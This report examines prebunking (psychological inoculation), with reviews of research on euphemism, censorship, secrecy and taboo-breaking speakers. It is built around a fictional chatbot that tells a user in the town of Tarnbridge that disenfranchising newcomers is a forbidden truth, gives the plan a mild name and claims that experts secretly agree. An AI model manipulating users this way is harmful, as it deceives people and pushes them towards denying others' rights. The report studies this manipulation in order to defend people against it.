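# Prebunking against AI that presents extreme views as forbidden truths

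## What prebunking is and how it is meant to work

Prebunking prepares people to resist manipulation before they encounter it. Someone warns them that an attempt to mislead them is coming, shows them a weakened example, and explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists also call this psychological inoculation because, like a vaccine, it uses a small, harmless dose to prepare people's defences for the real thing. They developed it to counter human persuaders. Whether it also protects people when an AI system argues for an extreme view is a newer question.

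Suppose a resident of the fictional town of Tarnbridge asks a chatbot about a coming referendum on the town charter. The chatbot answers that the town would run better under "heritage-weighted voting", and calls this a truth nobody in Tarnbridge may say aloud. It adds that political scientists accept this in private but would lose their jobs if they admitted it. In practice, "heritage-weighted voting" would take the vote away from newcomers.

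The answer combines three devices. The *forbidden-truth frame* presents a claim as true but suppressed, so every authority who rejects it seems to confirm it. *Euphemistic relabelling* gives the plan a mild, technical name that hides what it would do to the newcomers. The *secret-consensus claim* is that experts who reject the plan in public support it in private, which nobody can check. The three devices are harder to answer together than alone. A resident who looks up what political scientists have written will find that they oppose the plan, but the chatbot has already given the resident a reason to dismiss their opposition.

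In this report, a view is "extreme" if putting it into practice would threaten people's rights or safety, whatever its ideology. Heritage-weighted voting is extreme because it would strip some residents of the vote, and a plan by the newcomers to disenfranchise the old families would be just as extreme. A view isn't extreme just because it is unpopular. Many opinions that most experts reject threaten nobody's rights, and authorities have sometimes suppressed claims that were true, so a prebunk that taught people to distrust every unpopular opinion would do harm.

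### The steps of a prebunk

The standard account of prebunking has two parts, which Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) call forewarning and preemptive refutation in *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, a manual from the University of Cambridge, Google's Jigsaw unit and BBC Media Action. They advise including a "micro-dose" of the misinformation in the refutation. Treating the micro-dose and the practice that follows as separate steps makes the method easier to understand.

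The warning comes first and is meant to create what the theory calls *threat*. People feel threat, in this sense, when they realise that someone could argue them out of something they believe. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a 2026 review, describes threat as a threshold: people need enough of it to start defending their position, but more threat does not necessarily make them more resistant. An explicit warning is the usual way to create threat, but encountering a counterargument to a belief one had taken for granted can also create it.

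The weakened example comes next, and it has to be recognisable without being persuasive. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Their examples are fictitious, nonpolitical and meant to be funny (a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy* illustrates incoherence), so that no viewer has a political side to defend. A designer preparing the people of Tarnbridge might put all three devices into a similarly nonpolitical example, such as a car dealer who claims that all mechanics privately know brakes are a waste of money, that the industry forbids them to say so, and that the modern term is "momentum-preserving motoring".

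The refutation then explains why the trick fails. A ban on saying something is not evidence that it is true. A dealer who cites unnamed mechanics has given no source that anyone can check. The viewer also learns to ask what the pleasant name would mean in practice, such as at the next red light. The order can vary, and in the videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues the refutation comes before the examples.

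The next step is practice, much of which the designer doesn't see. Once people notice that a belief is open to attack, they may start to think of reasons for holding it, or apply the lesson to messages they come across. A game includes this practice, while a ninety-second video leaves it to the viewer.

### McGuire's experiments and their replication

The theory goes back to the social psychologist William McGuire, who wanted what he called a "vaccine for brainwash". He supposed people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments. If so, beliefs that nobody attacks should be the weakest, because their holders are confident and have no practice defending them. McGuire compared such a believer to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He therefore worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost everyone in a society shares and almost nobody questions, such as the value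 of brushing one's teeth.

In the first experiment, which McGuire published with Papageorgis in 1961, some participants read weak arguments against a truism together with refutations. Others read only arguments in its favour, and a control group read nothing. A few days later the participants faced a strong attack on the truism, and those who had read the refutations changed their minds least.

McGuire then tested whether the protection extends to new arguments. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire gave 168 University of Illinois students essays of about 600 words on four health truisms, under the pretence of testing their analytic thinking. The attack used either arguments that an earlier essay had refuted or new ones. Students rated their belief on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 with no essay and 9.94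 after an attack without a defence. The table gives the averages after an attack for students who had read a defence first.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive arguments only | does not apply | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supportive arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone kept belief close to its starting level when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but did not protect it when the attack used new ones. This is a concern for people facing a chatbot, which can always produce another argument. But McGuire ran this experiment in a single two-hour session. In two earlier studies, where the attack came two days or a week later, refutation had protected people against new arguments too. McGuire proposed that people need time to find support for a belief they have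 never had to defend, and that a supportive essay provides it immediately.

In the same data, the supportive essays raised belief to 13.48 before any attack, more than any other defence did, but they gave little protection afterwards. Measuring belief just after a lesson is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will withstand an attack.

McGuire's reports fall well short of modern statistical standards, and for six decades nobody directly replicated the first experiment. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues did so in *Sixty Years Later* (2023), with a plan they registered in advance and 679 students from three Dutch universities. They used two truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. The inoculation group (233 students) read arguments against each truism along with refutations, the supportive group (234) read arguments in favour, and the control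 group (212) read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack.

Belief fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale in the inoculation group, by 2.40 in the supportive group and by 2.22 in the control group. The prebunk therefore prevented a little over a third of the loss seen in the control group. The effect was larger on education, where the inoculated students lost 1.74 points and the control group lost 3.04. On antibiotics the losses were 1.06 and 1.40, a gap small enough to be chance. Fransen and colleagues suspect that the antibiotics essays, which they took from McGuire, had become dated.

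This is good evidence that the basic mechanism is real, but the situation tested was quite different from Tarnbridge. The attacks were written essays, with no speaker who could reply. McGuire thought it risky to generalise from such essays to attacks by friends or by an authority in the room, and a conversation with a chatbot differs from all of these. He also expected different results for controversial beliefs, because people who know their view is disputed are already motivated to defend it, and may even avoid a refutation that reminds them of the other side's case.

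It is unclear whether "every resident should have a vote" is a truism or a controversial claim. Fransen and colleagues give "democracy is good" as an example of a truism, and it seems plausible that many people hold it the way McGuire's students believed in brushing their teeth, firmly but without rehearsed reasons. Those people would then be good candidates for a prebunk. But truisms can lose that status over time. In a pilot test with 56 Dutch students, none of McGuire's original truisms still reached a score of 13 out of 15.

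### Kinds of prebunk

McGuire's prebunks were *issue-based*, meaning they refuted particular claims on one topic. In Tarnbridge, an issue-based prebunk would address the case for heritage-weighted voting, explain what the plan does, and show what political scientists actually publish about such schemes. A *technique-based* prebunk would teach residents to recognise a secret-consensus claim on any subject, perhaps using the car dealer example without mentioning voting.

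Harjani and colleagues see a trade-off between technique-based prebunks, which can cover many topics, and issue-based ones, which probably give stronger protection on the topic they address. Technique-based prebunks also appeal politically. PERIL's *Prebunking Against Online Hate*, a 2026 briefing from an extremism research lab at American University, presents prebunking as nonpartisan because it targets manipulation techniques, not people's opinions.

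Fransen and colleagues think that teaching techniques loses a benefit of the original method, which gave people stronger reasons for a belief they already held. A lesson about techniques gives them no such reasons, and they may see that a message is manipulative and still let it influence them. This objection is especially strong for extreme views. A resident who has learned only to spot the secret-consensus claim has learned nothing about why newcomers should keep the vote, and has no defence if the chatbot stops making that claim and argues openly for the plan.

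Prebunks can also be passive or active. *Passive* prebunks, such as videos, texts and infographics, give people the refutation. *Active* prebunks have people work out part of it themselves, now mostly through games. In *Bad News*, the player runs a fake-news operation and learns six techniques by using them. In *Harmony Square*, the player becomes "Chief Disinformation Officer" of a peaceful community and sets its residents against one another. Harjani and colleagues say that longer and more involving prebunks have larger, longer-lasting effects, but games cost more to make and fewer people will finish them.

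The evidence for that popular ranking is limited. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, notes that few studies compare active and passive prebunks directly. McGuire and Papageorgis had some participants write and others read, and according to Fransen and colleagues, the reported averages were the same.

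### What prebunking is not

Researchers and companies often use the word "prebunking" loosely. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) notes that it sometimes covers warnings and labels that do not meet the criteria for inoculation.

*Forewarning* alone tells people that persuasion is coming but gives them no refuted example. It may still have some effect. The climate paper mentions forewarnings among the anticipatory measures, and Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, observe that persuasion researchers usually keep the coming appeal secret, partly because they expect a warning to make people resist. A notice saying "this chatbot may try to influence you" is a forewarning, and a "false" tag that appears before a headline is more or less one too. A well-known comparison found that debunking worked better than prebunking,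 but Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, object that its "prebunk" was a bare true-or-false label, with no argument to learn from.

*Debunking* corrects a claim after people have seen it. It works, according to the American Psychological Association's statement, but it seldom removes the claim's whole effect, because people keep relying on the claim after they read the correction. The correction also has to reach the people who saw the claim, which is hard when they saw it in a private chat.

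An *accuracy prompt* draws people's attention to whether something is true, for instance by asking them to judge a headline before they scroll on. It teaches nothing about manipulation. Designers can combine it with a prebunk, and doing so affects the results.

### What trials measure

When a trial reports that a prebunk "worked", the claim can rest on any of several outcomes:

- *Technique recognition*: whether people correctly name the manipulation technique in a message.
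- *Perceived credibility*: how reliable or trustworthy they find the message.
- *Agreement*: how far they accept what it argues, or support the cause behind it.
- *Sharing intention*: whether they say they would pass it on.
- *Behaviour*: what they then do, such as sharing a post or choosing the next video.

Many trials also test discernment, the ability to tell manipulative or false content from fair or true content.

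People who get better at recognizing manipulation techniques may not get better at judging whether claims are true, partly because a headline can be true or false whether or not it is emotionally manipulative. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. They used true and false headlines based on real news, with and without emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Adding an accuracy prompt did help them do this, because they believed more of the true headlines.

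People who can identify manipulation when asked about it can also still miss it when no one asks. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed 3,832 people either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one, partway through a simulated feed, and recorded what they then liked, shared and lingered on. The prebunk reduced the sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one of the four experiments, and only slightly. In that experiment, the researchers had written all the posts, and the only manipulation in the feed was the kind the video had just explained. The effect on sharing disappeared when they added other manipulation techniques or used real tweets. A chatbot conversation may be closer to the mixed feed, since no one interrupts it to ask which technique is in use.

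A prebunking video's length may also affect how well it works. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026), 50-second videos helped people recognise manipulation techniques, tell manipulative posts from others and make better decisions about what to share. The 20-second versions still helped people recognise the techniques, but mostly did not help them judge which posts were manipulative.

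People can recognise the manipulation in a message and still like it. A Tarnbridge resident who resents the newcomers may name all three devices correctly and vote for the plan. Lewandowsky and Yesilada showed 591 people in the United Kingdom either a five-minute video on misleading rhetoric or one about bitcoin, followed by an extremist video. Those who had seen the prebunk rated the extremist video as less reliable (1.95 against 2.30 on a five-point scale), agreed with it somewhat less, and were less inclined to share it (1.44 against 1.64, both close to the bottom of the scale). Their support for its ideas was also lower, at 21.5 out of 100 against 25.6, but that difference could be due to chance. The prebunk did not change what participants chose to watch next, the trial's only measure resembling behaviour. That measure may have been a bad one, since Lewandowsky and Yesilada doubt that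 participants saw the videos on offer as running from mild to extreme.

Many of these trials measure whether people share content, which suits social media better than chatbots. The resident of Tarnbridge reads the chatbot's answer alone and may never forward it. The outcomes that matter in that case are whether the resident comes to agree with the answer and then how the resident votes.

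## Euphemisms that make extreme views sound moderate

The mild name is the easiest to miss of the three devices in the Tarnbridge chatbot's answer. A resident may notice the talk of a taboo or wonder who the silent political scientists are, but "heritage-weighted voting" just looks like the plan's name, and people need some name for the plan to discuss it.

The name changes what the resident pictures. "Heritage" suggests old buildings and "weighted" suggests careful arithmetic, and neither brings to mind a clerk turning a neighbour away from the polling station. Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi point out in *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* (2021) that a company that reports "facilitating payments" seems to have bought a legitimate service, while one that reports "bribes" has admitted a crime. They draw on a theory that people have rough templates of what wrongdoing looks like,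 and are more likely to judge an act in moral terms if it resembles one. The word "bribe" fits a template that a duller term for the same payment may not.

The name also makes it less socially risky to agree. A resident can tell colleagues that there is something to be said for heritage weighting, even if some of them are newcomers who would lose the vote. If one of them objects, supporters can deny the plain meaning and say they only want long experience of the town to count for something. *Propaganda*, Quaranto and Stanley's survey of the philosophical literature, describes how loaded words can add an idea to a conversation without the speaker proposing it. Listeners then get no natural moment to refuse it. Anyone who objects has to interrupt and argue about vocabulary, which makes the objector seem difficult.

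### Experiments on euphemism

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,906 US residents for four studies. Participants read short statements that described a person's action in either agreeable or disagreeable terms. In one pair, Emily worked at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse". In the first two studies, participants said how far they agreed with the action, and whether the statement was true, deceptive or strictly speaking a lie. In the third, they said what they thought of the speaker. In the fourth, some participants also received factual details about the event.

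Agreeable terms made people judge the actions more favourably, yet participants still considered both kinds of description largely truthful. They also rated speakers who used such terms as more moral and trustworthy than liars. This suggests that someone watching for lies will not be on guard against a euphemism, though a comparison with liars doesn't show that listeners trust a euphemistic speaker as much as a blunt one.

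The extra details in the fourth study weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, that learning more about an event is therefore one way to resist the influence of other people's wording. Walker also said the studies were limited because the people and events were fictional and participants knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests. Perhaps people discount euphemisms from a speaker they distrust.

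Farrow and colleagues have some evidence that distrust doesn't protect people from euphemisms. They divided 680 people in France into four equal groups and gave them six scenarios about companies. Two groups read about ethical practices and two about unethical ones, in either plain or euphemistic terms. Participants rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. Euphemisms made all the unethical practices except polluting a river seem less unethical, even to participants who thought companies were hypocritical. A resident of Tarnbridge who distrusts chatbots may likewise be swayed by their euphemisms.

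The petition results were less consistent. When the scenario described moral harassment of employees in plain words, 81% of participants said they would sign a petition against it, compared with 28% when it used a euphemism. The wording also made a statistically reliable difference for child labour and spreading sewage sludge, but not for bribery, layoffs or river pollution. So people who judge a practice more leniently don't always become less willing to oppose it.

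These results are harder to interpret because a euphemism and its plain equivalent often differ in meaning as well as tone. For example, Farrow and colleagues replace "child labor" with "hiring young employees", which could describe a firm that takes on school leavers. Some participants may therefore have responded sensibly to vaguer information. Manipulation is still a concern, since euphemisms work partly by being vague, but supplying the missing fact may help.

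Thoughtful people may not be much safer. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, had 38 participants read 40 short scenarios in three versions each while an electroencephalogram recorded their brain activity. In one version somebody might decide "to lie", in another "to conceal", and in the third to do something harmless. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the violations at 4.09 in plain words and 3.61 in euphemistic ones. The harmless versions averaged 0.74. People clearly still saw that something was wrong, but the euphemism took about half a point off its severity, even though every participant read both versions. (Concealing something is arguably a lesser offence than lying about it, so the gap may partly reflect a real difference.)

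The recordings differed reliably between the two wordings only from about 440 milliseconds after the key word. Gorodnicheva and colleagues take this to mean that readers understand a euphemism normally and then do less to reassess the act it describes. They had expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to resist the effect, but found no such relationship. With 38 participants, they could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the result does not support a prebunk that only tells people to think carefully.

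*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (Stanley and Neck, 2024) comes closest to testing a prebunk. Across studies with 3,081 people, euphemistic labels for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less severe and reduced people's wish to punish them. When Stanley and Neck then openly converted the euphemisms back into plain terms, the effect shrank but did not disappear, because participants did not adjust their judgements far enough.

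Debunking has the same weakness. A prebunk might avoid it by giving the resident the plain description first, so that there is no lenient first judgement to adjust. This is a guess, because these experiments did not test the effect of order.

### Whether exposing a coded appeal weakens it

Putting a euphemism into plain words only helps if people dislike what it means. Political scientists have argued about this for 25 years with coded racial appeals, messages that evoke race without mentioning it. Their experiments usually measure *racial priming*, in which a message makes people's existing racial attitudes count for more when they judge a candidate or policy.

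Tali Mendelberg's *The Race Card* (2001) gives the classic account of coded racial appeals, a subject Mendelberg revisited in *Racial Priming Revived* (2008). Mendelberg argued that these appeals work only while listeners don't notice the racial content. Most white Americans accept a norm of racial equality, so they reject an openly hostile message. A coded message stirs the same attitudes but lets listeners believe that race has nothing to do with their opinion. Once someone points out the racial content, listeners check their own reactions and the appeal loses force. Mendelberg's example was a 1988 presidential election advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. People now cite it as an obvious racial appeal, but that view began to spread only after Jesse Jackson accused the Bush campaign of racism late in the contest.

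In contrast to the older results, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018), in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric*, found that racial attitudes had a large influence on people's political judgements whether the message was coded or explicit. The influence was about the same in both cases across four nationally representative survey experiments. Many participants recognised the hostile content, but it no longer angered or disturbed them. Other researchers had already failed to replicate the older results. Valentino, Newburg and Neuner also studied presidential campaigns from 1984 onwards and found more racial rhetoric in 2016.

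Researchers still disagree about the reason. The usual explanation is that the norm of equality has weakened. *The "Racist Card"* (2026), a conference paper on why accusations of racism are losing political power, accepts that recent tests of Mendelberg's model have failed but proposes a different explanation.

If Mendelberg is right, a prebunk needs to do little more than translate "heritage-weighted voting," because residents who see what the plan does will hold back from supporting it. But if Valentino and colleagues are right, the translation may only teach residents to recognize the technique. A resident who learns that the plan would take the vote away from newcomers might approve of it. The prebunk would then also need to give the reasons for a belief, which Fransen and colleagues find missing from lessons about technique.

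The newer evidence is stronger for racial appeals in American campaigns, but it may not fully apply to Tarnbridge. The experiments measured how much people's existing attitudes shaped their opinions, not how many people support a policy under a mild name and drop it under a plain one. Some residents may have nothing against newcomers and support the plan because they misunderstand it. Putting the plan in plain words would help them whichever account is right.

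A policy name is also easier to translate than a code word. Quaranto and Stanley report an argument by the philosopher Justin Khoo about the word "welfare", which can bring racial stereotypes to mind. A speaker can praise the welfare system and then say that every negative stereotype about poor Black people is false, without contradiction. Khoo concludes that the stereotype is not part of the word's meaning and that listeners supply it from beliefs they already hold. Anyone who "translates" such a word is therefore making a claim about what people think, which the speaker can deny. But a resident can check what "heritage-weighted voting" means by looking up in the draft charter who would be allowed to vote. A prebunk is easier to defend if it describes what the charter would do and makes no claims about its supporters' motives.

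### A trial with subtle and blatant propaganda

*Inoculating against Persuasion by Scientific Racism Propaganda* (Hughes, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether subtlety changes how well a prebunk works. Scientific racism presents racial hierarchy as a finding of science, and it can be expressed very politely. Quaranto and Stanley describe an 1896 book by Frederick Hoffmann, full of statistics on death and crime among Black Americans. Hoffmann ruled out poor living conditions as the cause, but when white immigrants had similar problems, he recommended improving their living conditions. A reader who watches only for hateful language would find little to object to, because the prejudice lies in the double standard.

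The trial gave 404 participants either an inoculation or a control message. The propaganda was either a video or a meme, and either subtle or blatant, and the trial tested every combination. Inoculated participants generally found the propaganda less gratifying and its source less credible, and were less inclined to support that source. But these effects, and the effect on people's attitudes, varied with the medium and subtlety of the message. Hughes and colleagues conclude that inoculation only sometimes gives complete immunity, and at other times gives partial resistance that varies with the circumstances.

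Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations, with about fifty people in each. That is enough to show fairly well that the inoculation helped overall, but not to measure precisely how much subtlety mattered. Designers shouldn't test a prebunk on crude slogans and assume it will work equally well on a polite version. The material was also fixed, whereas a chatbot can switch to softer wording as soon as the resident objects.

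### The plain-words test

These findings suggest a simple exercise for Tarnbridge. The resident restates the policy in plain words, asks who would lose what, and then checks whether they still agree with it. A prebunk that teaches this exercise might read:

> You may soon hear someone promote a plan by giving it a pleasant name. Car dealers do this when they call vinyl seats "genuine leather imitation". One plan for our town is called "heritage-weighted voting". It would stop newcomers from voting in town elections, though they would still pay town taxes and live under the town's rules. Before you make up your mind, it may help to describe the plan without using its name. Would you accept it if it took away your vote?

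The nonpolitical example, vinyl seats, comes from Farrow and colleagues. The plain description comes before any argument for the plan and says what newcomers would lose and what they would still owe, because Walker and colleagues found that details weaken the influence of a well-chosen word. The last question is for residents who would accept the plan only because they would lose nothing themselves.

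The answers also show what kind of help a resident needs. If a resident liked "heritage-weighted voting" but rejects the plain version, they were responding to the name, and the translation may be enough. A resident who likes both versions has understood the plan and supports it, so further work on vocabulary won't help.

### Where the test fails

A list of suspicious terms for residents would go out of date quickly. If it contains "heritage-weighted voting", supporters can switch to "settled-resident suffrage", and a chatbot can produce a new name in every answer. Mild words also stop sounding mild and need replacing. Farrow and colleagues mention that "special needs" began as a euphemism and came to sound worse than the terms it replaced. They also cite a count of at least 48 euphemisms for getting fired in *The New York Times*. Social media companies have the same difficulty. According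 to the National Communication Association's *The plausible deniability playbook* (2025), white nationalist posts escape moderation when they use positive-sounding language, because platforms look for overt racism and particular hashtags.

Residents are therefore better off learning the question than the terms. But they may not remember a question taught entirely in the abstract. The CRIS Consortium's *Inoculations against racist misinformation* describes an Australian project which found that training may sometimes work better when it deals with specific topics and narratives, including racist ones. This is a reason to keep the town's own plan in the prebunk alongside the vinyl seats example.

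Some relabelling is also fair. People say that someone "passed away" to be kind, and everyone understands them. A milder phrase can also be more accurate. Farrow and colleagues note that "rehabilitating wrongdoers" may refer to a programme of support, of which "hiring ex-convicts" is only one part. Technical names are often harmless too. If Tarnbridge had a "registration period", the plain version might be that people who moved in last week have to wait until the next election to vote. Most residents would probably accept that rule under either name, so it would rightly pass the test. A prebunk that treated every technical term as a trick would make people worse at judging ordinary policy.

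The plain-language translation of a euphemism can also be slanted. "Stealing our neighbours' votes" is no more neutral than "heritage-weighted voting", and a prebunk that used it would do what it warns against. A reasonable check is whether an honest supporter of the plan would accept the description as accurate, even if they disliked the wording.

However, describing a policy accurately may reduce trust in the speaker. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) compared partisan phrases such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" with a neutral description, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Democrats and Republicans rated speakers who used their own side's language as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than those who used the neutral description. They considered speakers who used the other side's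 language untrustworthy and closed-minded. A town clerk who describes the Tarnbridge plan in neutral words may therefore earn less trust from its supporters than a neighbour who calls it "heritage-weighted voting".

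## Claims that a truth is suppressed and that experts secretly agree

A resident of Tarnbridge who puts "heritage-weighted voting" into plain words still has to deal with the chatbot's other two devices, the forbidden-truth frame and the secret-consensus claim, which are both about the people who reject the plan.

Psychologists have studied the parts of this rhetoric separately, in experiments on banned speeches, secret documents and speakers who break taboos. The speakers and authors were all human, and no experiment combined a ban with a claim of secret expert support. The experiments help explain why each part might work, but they can't show how strong the combined effect is.

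### Banned speeches

In 1973 Worchel and Arnold led people to expect a speech and then told them that a group had censored it. This made people want to hear the speech more and moved their opinions towards its position, whether or not they liked the group. Worchel and Arnold attributed this to *reactance*, the urge to resist when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to think or choose, since adopting the forbidden opinion is one way to take that freedom back.

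Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, looked for the limits of the effect with 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. The students expected to hear a tape arguing either that police should never be allowed on campus, which most of them opposed, or that mixed dorms were good for university life, which most supported. The experimenter then cancelled the tape because of an objection from either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, which they disliked. Some students also heard that the group had just spent two years studying the issue. A second experimenter asked for their opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree).

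| Who banned the speech | "No police on campus" | "Mixed dorms are good" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.44 | 7.21 |
| Liked group that had studied the issue | 17.52 | 5.00 |
| Liked group that had not | 12.42 | 4.86 |
| Disliked group that had studied the issue | 10.95 | 5.42 |
| Disliked group that had not | 11.50 | 4.99 |

No student heard either speech, but three of the four bans moved opinion on campus police by four points or more. The exception was a ban on a view students already rejected, by a group they liked and considered expert. Even in that case, students thought no better of the group's reasons for the ban than other students did when the YM-YWCA had made no study. Worchel and colleagues conclude that people react to the loss of freedom whatever the reason for it, so a censor gains little by explaining. The experiment was small, with six groups of a few students in each condition,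 and it measured opinions minutes after the ban.

A 1973 variation more closely resembles a chatbot offering a supposedly censored view. The experimenter told some participants that a group had censored the speech but that he would play it anyway. This restored their freedom to hear it, and their feelings about the censor now affected their views. They moved towards the speech's position if they disliked the censor and away from it if they liked the censor.

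The Tarnbridge chatbot also calls a view forbidden and then states it, so the resident has lost nothing. On this evidence, the forbidden-truth frame should work best on residents who dislike whoever they think forbade the view. The chatbot never says who that is, so each resident can imagine a culprit.

### Secret documents

A claim can also seem better informed because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a magazine article about the research, 97 people in the first experiment played State Department advisers and decided whether to back four foreign politicians, given one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. Support averaged 3.01 out of 5 when the favourable fact was supposedly secret and 2.53 when the unfavourable fact was.

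In the second experiment, students read two real policy papers about a sale of fighter jets. They rated papers at 7.46 on an 11-point scale when they thought the papers had been secret and 6.93 when they thought they were public (Richey, 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). The third experiment used a National Security Council memo. People who believed the memo had been secret also thought the council had acted more wisely on it, according to the researchers' New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

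These differences are modest and come from a field where secret information often is better. Participants could also see the document, whereas the chatbot only claims that a secret exists.

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found, however, that respondents generally disliked secret talks, and that secrecy was harder to justify when a government used it to avoid criticism at home. But people can resent the authorities for hiding something and also think it must be worth knowing because it was hidden.

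### Speakers who break taboos

The frame also improves the speaker's image. Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, asked how voters can find a politician authentic while knowing that the politician lies. They note that people often obey public norms they privately reject, so a politician who openly breaks those norms can seem to speak for everyone who has kept quiet. The establishment's anger makes this more believable. The researchers expected the appeal to work only on people who feel that the political system has stopped treating their group fairly.

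Two online experiments, with 424 and 400 participants, tested this using an invented student election about whether to ban alcohol on campus. After a sham personality test, participants were told that they were the same "type" as one of the two candidates. In some versions, the candidate who opposed the ban correctly said that the research behind it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In others, the research had appeared in one, so the same statement was an obvious lie, and the candidate added a sexist attack on the researchers. Participants rated the candidate's authenticity from 1 to 7.

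In the first experiment, some participants read that the student government served its own interests. Those who shared the candidate's type rated the liar at 5.61 and the truthful version at 3.68. When the student government seemed to be doing its job, the liar scored lower than the truthful version, 3.46 to 4.46.

The second experiment resembles Tarnbridge more closely. The aggrieved participants read that the college was siding with newcomers against its own traditions. They rated the liar at 5.22 and the truthful candidate at 4.71, a much smaller gap. Without the grievance, the ratings were 3.68 and 4.72. Long-standing residents who think the town hall favours newcomers are therefore the most likely audience for the chatbot's talk of forbidden truth.

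But people can find someone authentic without believing them. In a survey that Hahl and colleagues ran after the 2016 American election, most Trump supporters recognised one of his best-known falsehoods as false and still considered him highly authentic. A prebunk that only corrects the facts might not weaken this kind of appeal.

Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino (2020), in *Tell It Like It Is*, used wording closer to the forbidden-truth frame. In their first experiment, 415 people read a senator's remarks on immigration or transgender policy. In one version, the senator used insulting language and ended by admitting that this might be politically incorrect to say, "but it's true". In the other, the senator used considerate language and called the remarks politically correct but true. Participants rated the insulting senator as less easily influenced by other people (3.66 against 4.06 on a seven-point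 scale), but also as colder (3.74 against 4.33 for warmth).

The two versions differed in opinion as well as vocabulary, so a second experiment, with 305 people, changed only the name for a group, for example by replacing "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants". The results were similar. Conservatives accounted for most of the difference in authenticity and liberals for most of the difference in warmth. The pattern reversed in a later experiment when the insult targeted people conservatives sympathised with, such as poor white Americans, so ideology mattered less than these results suggest.

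The impression of independence can also be wrong. In the last experiment, pairs of people debated politics, and one of each pair had instructions to speak either correctly or incorrectly. Their partners thought the politically correct debaters were easier to persuade, but both kinds of debater reported being persuaded to a similar degree. (After critics accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, Schroeder audited this one for Many Co-Authors' *Living #20*. Gino had not collected or analysed any of its data, and the two errors Schroeder found did not change the conclusions.)

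It is unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot. Hahl and colleagues think the taboo-breaker gains credibility by giving up social acceptance, and a chatbot has no job or friends to lose. But the Tarnbridge chatbot takes credit for breaking a taboo while using a euphemism for the plan, which might make it seem as authentic as a blunt speaker but less cold.

### What the frame does to the evidence

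Feelings about bans and brave speakers explain only part of the frame's effect. The frame also contains an argument. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how that argument works. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that Tarnbridge would run better under heritage-weighted voting, and then learns that political scientists deny it. How much this should matter depends on what experts would do in each case. Say they would deny such a claim 10% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Then the chance that the claim is true, given the denial, is

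(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.027

or about 3%. It may be easier to picture 1,000 claims like this one, of which 200 are true. Experts deny 20 of the true claims and 720 of the false ones. Only 20 of the 740 claims they deny are true.

The chatbot now says that experts would lose their jobs if they admitted the truth. If the resident accepts this, they would expect experts to deny true claims 90% of the time too. Experts would then deny 180 of the 200 true claims and 720 of the 800 false ones, so 20% of the denied claims would be true, the same share as among all 1,000 claims. The experts' denial would therefore no longer count as evidence against the plan, even though the chatbot's explanation adds no evidence for it.

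| Experts would deny a true claim | Experts would deny a false claim | Belief after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90% of the time | 3% |
| 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 12% |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 20% |
| 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 27% |

In the second row, a resident only half accepts the chatbot's story. The resident's belief still ends up more than four times as high as it would have been without the story, so the frame can do harm even when it doesn't fully convince anyone.

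In the last row, the experts' denial counts in the plan's favour. People reason this way when they say that nobody would bother to suppress nonsense. The argument works only if experts deny true claims more often than false ones, which could happen with claims so obscure that experts ignore the false ones. It makes little sense for a plan on the ballot, because reporters will ask political scientists about any such plan, good or bad.

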